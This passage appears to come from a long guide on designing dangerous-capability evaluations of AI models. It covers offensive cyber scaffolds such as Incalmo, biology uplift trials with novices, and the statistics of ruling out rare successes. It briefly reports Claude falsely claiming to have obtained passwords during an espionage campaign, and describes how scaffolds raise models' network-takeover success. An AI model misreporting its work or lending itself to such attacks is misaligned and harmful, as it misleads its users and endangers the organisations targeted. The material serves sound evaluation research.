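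On another set of tests, the model had to make a program crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score in one attempt rose from 0.16 with Meta's set-up to 0.36 with Naptime, but most of this gain came from Naptime's more reliable software for detecting memory errors, rather than from the model's tools. When Glazunov and Brand added only that software to Meta's set-up, the score rose to 0.32. Without that comparison, they would have credited the whole gain to the scaffold. The scaffold helped more over ten attempts, where the model scored 0.69 with it and 0.40 with better detection alone.

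### Listing the differences

If a test is harder than the real attack would be, a model may fail it only because it lacks a tool the attacker would have. Failing a test that is easier than the real attack is stronger evidence of inability than failing one that is equally hard.

Evaluators can go through the attack in their threat model step by step, listing what the attacker would have that the test doesn't provide and what obstacles the attacker would face that the test leaves out.

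| Missing from the test | Test is too | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search, code tools, specialist software | Harsh | The model has to recall or work out what it could have looked up or computed |
| A good scaffold | Harsh | The attacker can download one |
| Other models | Harsh | Another model may do the step that this one fails or refuses |
| Accounts and money | Harsh | The attacker can sign up for services and buy what the model can't make |
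| Elapsed time | Harsh | Some steps involve waiting, however few tokens they take |
| Feedback from the target | Harsh | The model can't tell a near miss from a hopeless idea |
| Defenders, alarms, penalties for mistakes | Lenient | The model can be as noisy and careless as it likes |
| The work of getting in | Lenient | The attacker has to find a way into the system first |

A test can accidentally put the model under harsher conditions than the people who did the same task for comparison. METR lists several examples, such as websites that block visitors who behave like bots and restrictions on the test computer that are tighter than anyone intended. Whatever the model is working on may also expire while it waits for a busy server. METR counts these problems as faults in the test, to be fixed before anyone scores the model.

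Evaluators may stop noticing what is missing from a test they built. METR wants them to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to find one.

### Improving a cyber agent for less than $36

An attacker doesn't have to accept a scaffold as it comes. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much someone could improve an agent with eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. They used a Qwen model that anyone can download and 36 capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high school students. With a standard scaffold, the agent solved 58% of the exercises on average in one attempt. The best improvement raised this by more than 40%, to at least

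$$0.58 \times 1.4 \approx 0.81$$

The agent had no help from a stronger model or a human expert. Wei and colleagues tried five changes:

- more attempts at each exercise;
- more steps within each attempt;
- having the model read its latest failure and rewrite its own instructions;
- training the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign its scaffold.

Rewriting the instructions worked best on this budget, better than simply trying again. Part of its gain over the single-attempt 58% still comes from having several attempts.

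An attacker can make several attempts only if they can start afresh after each failure, for example by attacking a copy of the program on their own computer. A live system may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. If the target reacts, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks, which took more computation for the same gain in their experiments.

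The 40% figure may not carry over to better models or harder tasks. But evaluators could have spent the $36 themselves, so they would have had little justification for reporting 58% as the most an attacker could get from this model.

### Turning plans into actions

A model may be able to plan an attack but still fail because it can't carry out the steps. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes software that carries them out for the model. The model chooses a broad task, such as scanning part of a network, and conventional programs perform it. Other programs record what the attack has found, and the model can consult that record.

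Singer and colleagues tested this on 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 computers. They counted a network as a success if the system reached at least one important target, such as a key database, in any of five trials. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 networks when it wrote the commands itself, using instructions an expert had helped write, and on 37 with Incalmo. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

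To find out which parts of Incalmo mattered, Singer and colleagues removed pieces of it on ten of the networks. Without the broad tasks, none of the ten models succeeded on any network, even though they could still choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions. Without access to the records, models succeeded on between one and five fewer networks. Singer and colleagues also replaced the conventional programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and used the same model for planning. This setup failed on all three networks they tried. When they replaced only one program at a time, it could succeed on all three, depending on which program they replaced.

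Sonnet 4 could rarely carry out these attacks with only a command line. An evaluator who tested it only this way would be wrong to conclude that it was no use to an attacker, because an attacker could download Incalmo for free and give it to the model.

There is some evidence that the danger comes from the model and not just from Incalmo. Caldera, a conventional attack-simulation program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, also got almost nowhere on the ten networks. But Caldera differs from Incalmo in other ways too. A fairer comparison would have a simple script choose Incalmo's tasks and count how many networks it got through.

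Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo after studying how earlier systems failed on ten of the 40 networks, so it may suit those ten unusually well. That can't explain most of the result, because Incalmo must have succeeded on at least 27 of the other 30. But the practice networks contained only known flaws, and nobody was defending them.

### Tools in biology tests

FutureHouse's troubleshooting test, in which only the human experts had tools, was part of a 2024 biology benchmark called LAB-Bench. In later runs, models had some of the missing tools. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers four models whose weights are public. A search tool greatly improved the models' scores on questions that usually require finding a particular scientific paper, and these were the only questions in the benchmark on which the models did better than the experts. The tool may have made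 the search too easy, though, since Meta had loaded it with every paper the questions were about, while an attacker's model would have to find the right one among millions.

Meta gave the models a programming tool with specialist software for questions about DNA and protein sequences, and they still did worse than the experts. The models also scored below the experts on the troubleshooting questions, but Meta gave them no tools for those, so the comparison was as uneven as in 2024.

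*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder successor to the benchmark, with and without web search and code execution. Tools helped a great deal with finding information in papers, patents and clinical trials. They also helped with sequence tasks and narrowed the differences between models on them. Questions about specialist databases remained among the hardest even with tools. A model with web search can reach the right database and still be unable to find the right entry.

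These results could easily mislead someone arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Models did very poorly when they had to fetch a sequence themselves, but much better when the sequence was in the instructions or an attached file. An attacker who can find the sequence could paste it in. GPT-5.2 Pro got artificially low scores with attached files because its interface didn't accept the right file types.

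The missing tools held models back on parts of the 2024 benchmark, but the later runs don't show that tools would have closed the gap in troubleshooting. Whether they would have matters less now that newer models have outscored most experts on a different troubleshooting test, in virology.

Evaluators can avoid this kind of dispute by stating what each side had. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, reports that its human experts had at most five hours per task, were paid $200 for each task they finished, and were not allowed to use AI. The researchers checked for AI use with screenshots and by comparing the experts' answers with those of models. Readers need the same detail about the models' tools and time limits to interpret a low score.

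### When the test is easier than the attack

Many cyber tests, like AISI's practice networks, are lenient because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Evaluators can estimate how much this leniency strengthens the evidence from a model's failure.

Suppose a model fails all 30 of its attempts to take over an undefended practice network. If the attempts are independent, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate there is below about 10%. If defenders would stop half of the takeovers that would otherwise succeed, its success rate against a defended network would be below about 5%.

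The evaluators can't get the figure of one half from this model, because it fails with or without defenders. They need a stronger model, or people, able to take over the undefended network. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, allows a similar comparison because it varies the security protections on each task to isolate their effect. The Decoder reports that AISI plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and people who respond to incidents. If AISI ran the same models on the same network with and without those defences, it could measure how lenient its current tests are.

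Removing people from a test can also make it harder for the model. A practice network without defenders usually has no employees either, so the model can't trick anyone into giving it a password.

Evaluators also cannot assume that making a test easier than a real attack in one way makes up for making it harder in another. When Meta tested its four models on ten practice computers, it told them what kinds of flaw were present, and whenever a model failed a step, Meta gave it the result and let it try the next one. But it limited them to basic command-line and programming tools, and to 15 minutes for each of ten attempts. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average, and none fully took over a computer.

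The hints helped most with finding the flaws, but a model still had to exploit those flaws, and better tools would probably help with that. Meta accepts that basic tools may have led it to underestimate the models. The failures are therefore good evidence that these models couldn't finish the job with basic tools, but much weaker evidence that they would fail for an attacker with something like Incalmo. The time limit is less of a worry, because Meta had seen that successful attempts usually finished well before 15 minutes. But those attempts used the same basic tools, and a model with better ones might make good use of an extra hour.

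### A worked list

In this invented evaluation, a developer wants to rule out that its model, which failed 30 times on the practice network, would enable an amateur with $1,000 and three months to take over a small company's network. The evaluators can close each difference between the test and the attack by giving the model what the attacker would have, or bound it by finding out how much it could matter. Otherwise they leave it open and say so.

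| Difference | Direction | Status | What the evaluators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first version of the test had no web search | Harsh | Closed | Added it |
| It had no specialist security software | Harsh | Closed | Installed the free tools that experts recommended |
| It used only the developer's own scaffold | Harsh | Closed | Switched to the public scaffold that did best on practice tasks |
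| The model could not see how the network responded | Harsh | Closed | Showed it every reply and error message |
| The model works alone, but the attacker can use other models | Harsh | Left open | Nothing |
| The model has no money or accounts | Harsh | Bounded | Completed for the model the two steps on which money would help; it still failed |
| Each attempt lasts 6 hours, not three months | Harsh | Bounded | Let five attempts run for 48 hours; none got further |
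| The model gets a fresh network after each failure | Lenient | Left open | Nothing |
| The model starts inside the network | Lenient | Left open | Nothing |
| Nobody defends the network | Lenient | Bounded | Tried a stronger model with and without monitoring, which stopped half of its takeovers |

The 30 failures come from the final version of the test, after the evaluators had made the four changes marked as closed.

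The evaluators asked experts which steps money could help with, then gave the model those steps already completed. This helped the model at least as much as $1,000 could have, but only if the experts picked the right steps. It is often the easiest way to account for money, because evaluators don't need to give the model a bank account or guess what it would buy.

The bound on time is weaker, because five attempts are few and 48 hours is a small part of three months. The bound would be more convincing if the records showed the model repeating itself after the second hour than if the model was still finding new things when time ran out.

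The developer can leave in place the differences that made the test easier than a real attack, because they only make its conclusion more cautious, but it has to address the lack of access to other models. From this test it can claim that an amateur using this model alone would probably fail, but the amateur in the threat model could also download another one. To close this gap, the evaluators could let the model hand any step to the best publicly available models and run another 30 attempts. It wouldn't be enough for the developer to point out that the test had no defenders, because if a second model raised the success rate on the undefended network to 60%, monitoring that stopped half of the takeovers would still let the amateur succeed 30% of the time.

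## Testing people and models working together over time

An attacker using a model can split the task into parts, do the parts the model fails, notice its mistakes and pick the best of several answers, while the model fills gaps in the attacker's knowledge. Evaluators who count only the tasks a model finishes by itself can miss what the two could do together.

In this invented example, a task has ten steps. The model has a 0.95 chance of success at eight of them and a 0.1 chance at the other two. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing alone is

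$$0.95^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7%. A person has a 0.8 chance at each of the two steps the model finds hard, but only 0.3 at each of the other eight, and would finish alone about once in 24,000 tries. If the person does the two hard steps and leaves the rest to the model, their chance of success is

$$0.95^8 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.42$$

or 42%. Evaluators who gave the model 20 attempts at the whole task would most likely see no successes, because the chance of that is 88%. If they scored each step separately, they would find the two weak steps and could ask whether the attacker can do them.

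A person can also help in other ways:

| What the person does | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% |
| Picks the right one of ten answers at each hard step, if there is one | 28% |
| Does the two hard steps | 42% |
| Does the two hard steps, catches half of the model's other mistakes and has it try those steps once more | 52% |

The person in the second row can't do the hard steps at all but can recognise a correct answer. This assumption is more realistic for hacking than for laboratory work, where feedback is slower.

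### Measuring how much help a model needs

Attackers already divide work between people and models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimated that its model Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. They also had to allow for false reports, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A test of whether Claude could run the whole campaign without people would have measured a capability the attackers didn't need.

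Google DeepMind had tried to measure this kind of help a year earlier. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues had experts assist agents that couldn't finish a task alone, for example by choosing among several actions the model proposed. They measured the help in bits, the unit of information. Choosing one of eight equally likely options takes 3 bits, because $2^3 = 8$. This distinguished an agent that needed a little help from one that needed an expert to do most of the work, although both had failed on their own.

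In the ten-step example, each hard step needs

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 3.3$$

bits of help, and each easy step less than 0.1, which makes about 7.2 bits for the whole task. That is very little help. But seven bits that are obvious to a virologist may be out of reach for a beginner, and the count is the same for both. Evaluators therefore also need to record where the expert stepped in, and to find out whether the attacker could have done the same. The most direct way to find out is to test people who resemble the attacker.

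### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Luca Righetti, who had called for harder tests in 2024, was one of its senior authors. The participants were mostly undergraduates with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

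Participants all had four hours of training in using language models, then up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody taught them how to use it. They received goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

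The main outcome was completing three tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

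Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. People with models also completed cell culture about six days sooner.

Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison. The ratio of the two success rates on the main outcome was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

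The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimated that models would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But the estimate is consistent with a comparison of individual steps. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher success rate at 21 of them. Models probably gave these novices a modest amount of help, mostly in starting tasks and getting further through them.

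The records also show that the models gave participants usable instructions for cell culture, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. People with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question. Two in five people with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

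The trial was harder than a real attempt in that participants couldn't message anyone or study the subject outside the sessions. But they had a laboratory and materials, and the researchers gave them some of the ingredients for the later tasks, which made it easier. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. For an inability argument, the trial is useful evidence about untrained people who each worked alone with models from mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about a small team with one experienced member or about the models of late 2026.

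### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit from models of the same generation. Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5% for those without.

The study had 57 participants and eight benchmarks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who could program and had studied science or engineering, each typically did one long task in one condition. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

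With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, so part of the novices' lead may have come from having more time.

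On one benchmark, a virology design task, models made no clear difference. Novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that described the method, so the models had less to add. How useful a model appears therefore depends on what the comparison group already has. An attacker without that paper might get more help from a model than this result suggests.

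The manual skill that laboratory work needs, which is at issue in the dispute over tacit knowledge, can't be the whole explanation for the gap between the two studies. Even with models, the novices in the laboratory had trouble finding the right DNA sequences and reagents, which is work done at a computer. They also had to produce a working sample, whereas many of Zhang's participants only had to choose the correct statements from a list.

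Time mattered in both studies. On most of Zhang's benchmarks, novices with models kept improving as they worked, while the scores of those without models hardly changed. If the researchers had stopped after the first hour, they would have measured a smaller benefit.

### Biologists working with model specialists

Novices may get little from a model because they don't know biology, because they don't know how to use models, or both. Anthropic combined both kinds of expertise in a test for its system card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing report it published with the models on 1 September 2026. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. They had 16 hours to write a plan for protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease.

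Two of the teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best general team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise, concluded that generalists with the model could largely make up for their lack of specialist knowledge on this task. Despite this result, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare expertise.

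Five teams are too few to show that specialists and generalists were equal. Chance alone would put the two specialist teams in first and second place one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two teams out of five. So even the best possible ranking for the specialists wouldn't have been statistically significant, however large their true advantage was.

The system card also describes no teams that worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure uplift. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model, but people may be poor judges of this. In Hong's trial, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models helped.

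Anthropic has since released a successor, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of a larger exercise from the new system card. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another, about rare-earth metals, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days.

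This estimate suggests that the model mainly saved time. The graders evidently thought that people could do the work, but that it would take them 15 working days. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, more than seven times as long as the exercise. Whether saving time counts as uplift depends on the threat model. Saving time may matter little to a state laboratory with years to spare, but a great deal to a group that expects the police to find it within a month.

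The highest-rated report came from a team of experts on such viruses, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Some of the problems teams reported came from their products and tools, so a team with better tools might have done better with the same model. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model is probably below the threshold, but doubts that exercises like this would give advance warning when somebody learns to work around the models' weaknesses.

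### When people make the result worse

Adding a person doesn't always help. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices who were using models:

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) |

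The last row is the clearest case of a person and a model together doing better than the model alone. However, a few participants had found questions from that benchmark posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. Refusals don't seem to have hindered the novices much, since about 90% of those with models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. The novices lost points partly by relying on the models too little, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

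*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments led by Michelle Vaccaro, found a similar pattern in ordinary work. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something.

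The ten-step example shows how a person can also lower the chance of success. If the person who does the two hard steps also overrules one in ten of the model's correct answers on the other eight, the pair's chance of success drops from 42% to 18%. That is still far better than the model's 0.7% alone, because the model needed help with the two hard steps. If the model could instead do each of the ten steps with a 0.95 chance of success, it would finish the task alone 60% of the time, and a person who overruled one in ten of its correct answers on all ten steps would cut this to 21%.

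People can also trust a model too much. Anthropic's system card describes calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, and the others tended to carry them into their plans. This supports the view that a novice would fail at a long task, where one wrong figure can ruin weeks of work. But Mythos 5.1 readily revised its plans when challenged, so even modest skill might be enough to correct many of the errors a novice would miss. An attacker could also ask a second model to check the first one's answers.

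The meta-analysis shows average results, so developers can't use it to argue that people would only make a model perform worse. An attacker who notices that the model does better alone can let it work without help. Evaluators should therefore compare the score of the person and model together with the model's own score, and base the argument on whichever is higher.

### Designing a trial that could rule out uplift

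Vaccaro and colleagues, in their 2026 proposal for measuring harmful uplift, would build this comparison into every trial. They want at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Besides the uplift ratio, they propose a synergy ratio,

$$S = \frac{\text{performance of person with model}}{\max(\text{person alone},\ \text{model alone})}$$

which is above 1 only if the pair beats both. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Zhang's novices scored 25.3% and the models alone 49.2%, so the ratio was about 0.5. Evaluators who saw a ratio like that should suspect that the participants weren't getting the best out of the model.

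Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a small trial will often find no significant difference even if the model helps a great deal. They recommend an equivalence test instead. Before the trial, evaluators choose the smallest uplift that would worry them (the proposal's example is a fivefold improvement), and afterwards they claim safety only if the results exclude it.

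By that standard, Hong's trial was more reassuring than its lack of statistical power suggests. The confidence interval for the main outcome had an upper limit of 2.62, so the result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make such novices five times as likely to finish. It can't rule out a doubling, which might also matter if the threat model involves thousands of potential attackers.

The smaller the uplift that worries evaluators, the more people they need to test. The table shows roughly how many people give a 95% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

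| Success rate without model | With model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% (fivefold) | 45 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (double) | 440 |
| 30% | 60% (double) | 55 |

Few developers could put 880 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. They would need far fewer participants if they chose a task that about a third of people can do without a model, such as an intermediate stage of the full procedure. They would then have to argue that a model's help with this stage is good enough evidence of how much it would help with the rest.

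Many published trials have been much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, four of which give no sample size. One had eight people per condition and another had ten. If none of ten people using a model succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

A trial also has to last long enough. If 5% of participants finish a task in eight weeks, and the rest have the same chance in each later eight-week period, 26% would have finished after 48 weeks. The real share could be higher if people improve with practice, or lower if they give up. Evaluators can either run the trial for as long as the attacker would have, or plot the share of participants who have finished by the end of each week and continue until it stops rising.

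The participants' skills should match those in the threat model. Hong and colleagues tested people who each worked alone, so their results can't rule out uplift for a pair in which one person has worked in a laboratory and the other uses language models every day. Testing the two people separately wouldn't rule it out either, because they could each fail alone, as the person and the model almost always do in the ten-step example, but succeed together.

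Four hours of training in using the model is probably too little for a trial meant to rule out a dangerous capability. An attacker with several months would learn which questions work, when to ask for a second opinion and when to send a photograph. Hong's participants had eight weeks to learn this, but those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Evaluators can check the training before the main trial by having participants answer written questions with the model. Participants who score lower than the model does alone need more practice.

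Evaluators could save money by having a second model play the user. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommended this in November 2026 for testing how models behave over a whole conversation. It may work less well for measuring uplift, because a model playing a novice might ask better questions than a real novice would, and it can't make physical mistakes such as dropping a sample.

Ruling out a dangerous capability for a particular attacker may require a very different trial from Hong's. The last column is for an invented threat model in which a biology graduate and a friend skilled at using AI models spend six months on an attack.

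| | Hong and colleagues | Trial for this threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 156 hours over eight weeks | Six months, or until the share who finish stops rising |
| Participants | Novices working alone | Pairs with the same two kinds of skill |
| Training in model use | Four hours | Until pairs at least match the model's own score on written questions |
| Conditions | People with and without models | The same, plus the model alone on any part it can do |
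| Size | 76 and 77 people | Enough pairs to exclude the smallest uplift that matters |

Evaluators can sometimes avoid such a large trial by testing people who are clearly more skilled than the attacker. If 12 pairs, each made up of an experienced biologist and a model specialist, all failed a sound proxy, the success rate of such pairs would probably be below 22%, and an amateur's would be lower still. If the pairs succeed, however, their existing knowledge may be the reason, and the evaluators would have to go back to testing novices.

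The low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 are evidence of this kind, because some of the teams included experts. But the teams had 16 hours. A well-resourced team could spend months improving the plan, trying parts of it in a laboratory and going back to the model with the results.

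## Allowing for many attempts

A model that succeeds at a harmful task once in a hundred attempts will look incapable in most tests. If evaluators try it ten times, all ten attempts will fail about 90% of the time. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

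$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. The attempts can come from different people. If a thousand attackers each try once at a task with a success rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 63%.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all $n$ of its trials. Evaluators can ask how high its true success rate could be before a result this bad became surprising. At 95% confidence, they look for the rate at which $n$ straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

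$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is good enough above about 30 trials. For 10 trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance for an attacker with 100 attempts at that rate |
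|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column equals $1-0.05^{k/n}$, so it depends only on the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the evaluators' trials. If the evaluators try as often as the attacker will and fail every time, they still can't rule out a 95% chance that the attacker succeeds. To lower the chance they can't rule out to 5%, they need about 58 trials for every attempt the attacker can make. At AISI's average of $10 per cyber attempt, the attacker's 100 attempts would cost $1,000 and the evaluators' 5,840 would cost $58,400, for a single task.

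Developers have usually allowed far fewer attempts. According to Wei and colleagues, system cards show that OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts at each cyber task and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30.

The figures in the table are worst cases, and an attacker's likely chance of success is lower. Someone who considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing 300 failures should now estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 25% chance of succeeding, rather than the table's 63%. Someone with good reasons to think the task was beyond the model should estimate an even lower chance. But a developer who claims to have ruled out a capability needs the worst case to be acceptable.

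The usual error bars hide the problem. Evaluators often calculate them as

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of trials that succeeded. If that share is zero, the error bar has no width, whether there were 3 trials or 3,000. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a lot of data, and *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that such methods usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small benchmarks.

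Resampling the results doesn't help either, because a sample drawn from nothing but failures contains only failures. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes a test of a random procedure with a known success rate of 1 in 70, or 1.43%. The procedure failed all 256 trials, which had a 2.5% chance of happening. The rule of three would have given an upper limit of 1.2%, below the true rate. A 95% limit can fall below the true rate one time in twenty, even when the test is done correctly. The researchers used a slightly more cautious interval, with an upper limit of 1.48%, which just included the true rate.

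Zeros can also accumulate across a whole study. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) set software tools to break at random, as rarely as once in 10,000 uses. At the three rarest settings, no tool broke in any of the 90 batches of up to 50 trials. The researchers calculated that about 88 of those batches should have had no breakages anyway. On a graph, these results look the same as an effect that has really vanished.

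### Deciding how many trials are enough

Two works from 2026 try to turn this arithmetic into rules for evaluators. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat inability as a claim that has to pass a statistical test. Evaluators first choose a limit for the success rate, $p_0$. They may conclude that the model's success rate is below $p_0$ only if a model with a success rate of $p_0$ would rarely do as badly as the tested model did. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

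They also describe a way to use fewer trials. Suppose evaluators want to tell a model that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and will accept a 5% risk of each kind of mistake. If they fix the number of trials in advance, they need about 630, and can conclude that the model has the lower rate if it succeeds at most twice. In a sequential test, they update the odds between the two rates after every trial and stop once the odds favor one strongly enough. A model with the lower rate would then need about 390 trials on average, and one that never succeeded would need about 325. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say this saves up to 40% of the trials when the capability is absent. The evaluators have to choose the stopping rule before they begin, because otherwise they could stop after a lucky run.

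Testing for several capabilities requires more trials. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the limit, evaluators who accepted a 5% risk on each would have a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the ten tests. With a limit of 1%, each test then needs 528 straight failures instead of 299.

The method assumes independent trials and requires a choice of $p_0$. Policy phrases such as "significantly help" don't specify a success rate, but the threat model can provide one if it includes the number of attempts the attacker gets. If the attacker gets 100 attempts and the overall chance of success must be at most 5%, the success rate per attempt can be at most 0.05%.

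Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a single clean result can move somebody's belief that a model is dangerous. She writes about tests of whether models produce harmful text, but the mathematics also fits failed capability tests. She compares a model that does something harmful at a worrying rate $p$ with one that does it half as often. After $n$ clean trials, the odds that the model is the worrying one fall by a factor of

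$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n$$

With 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, the factor depends heavily on $p$. The last column compares the worrying model with one that never succeeds, which suits an inability argument better.

| Worrying rate | Kaur's comparison | Compared with a model that never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 186 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 1.05 |

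Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are good evidence about common harms and almost worthless for rare ones. In her comparison, cutting the odds of a worrying rate of harm tenfold would take 458 clean trials if that rate is 1%, but 46,049 if it is 0.01%. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 trials, no clean result can halve the odds once the rate is below about 1 in 72,000. She recommends that they then look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

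Her comparison is stricter than most inability arguments need, since halving a rate is a small difference to detect. But the right-hand column shows that an easier comparison makes the test informative only at a success rate of 1%. At lower rates, 520 failures provide little evidence under either comparison.

How much evidence is enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. A clean result then has to cut those odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 trials at a worrying rate of 1%.

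Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that her harm rates are assumptions. The rates also depend on how the evaluators score the results. If they count partial successes, the event becomes more common and they need fewer trials to draw conclusions about it, but those conclusions are then about partial successes.

### Forecasting from small samples

Evaluators who can't run thousands of trials may still be able to estimate a low success rate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, measures the probability of a harmful answer, which contains more information than pass or fail. A language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce, so researchers can calculate how likely it was to give a particular harmful answer even when it gave a harmless one.

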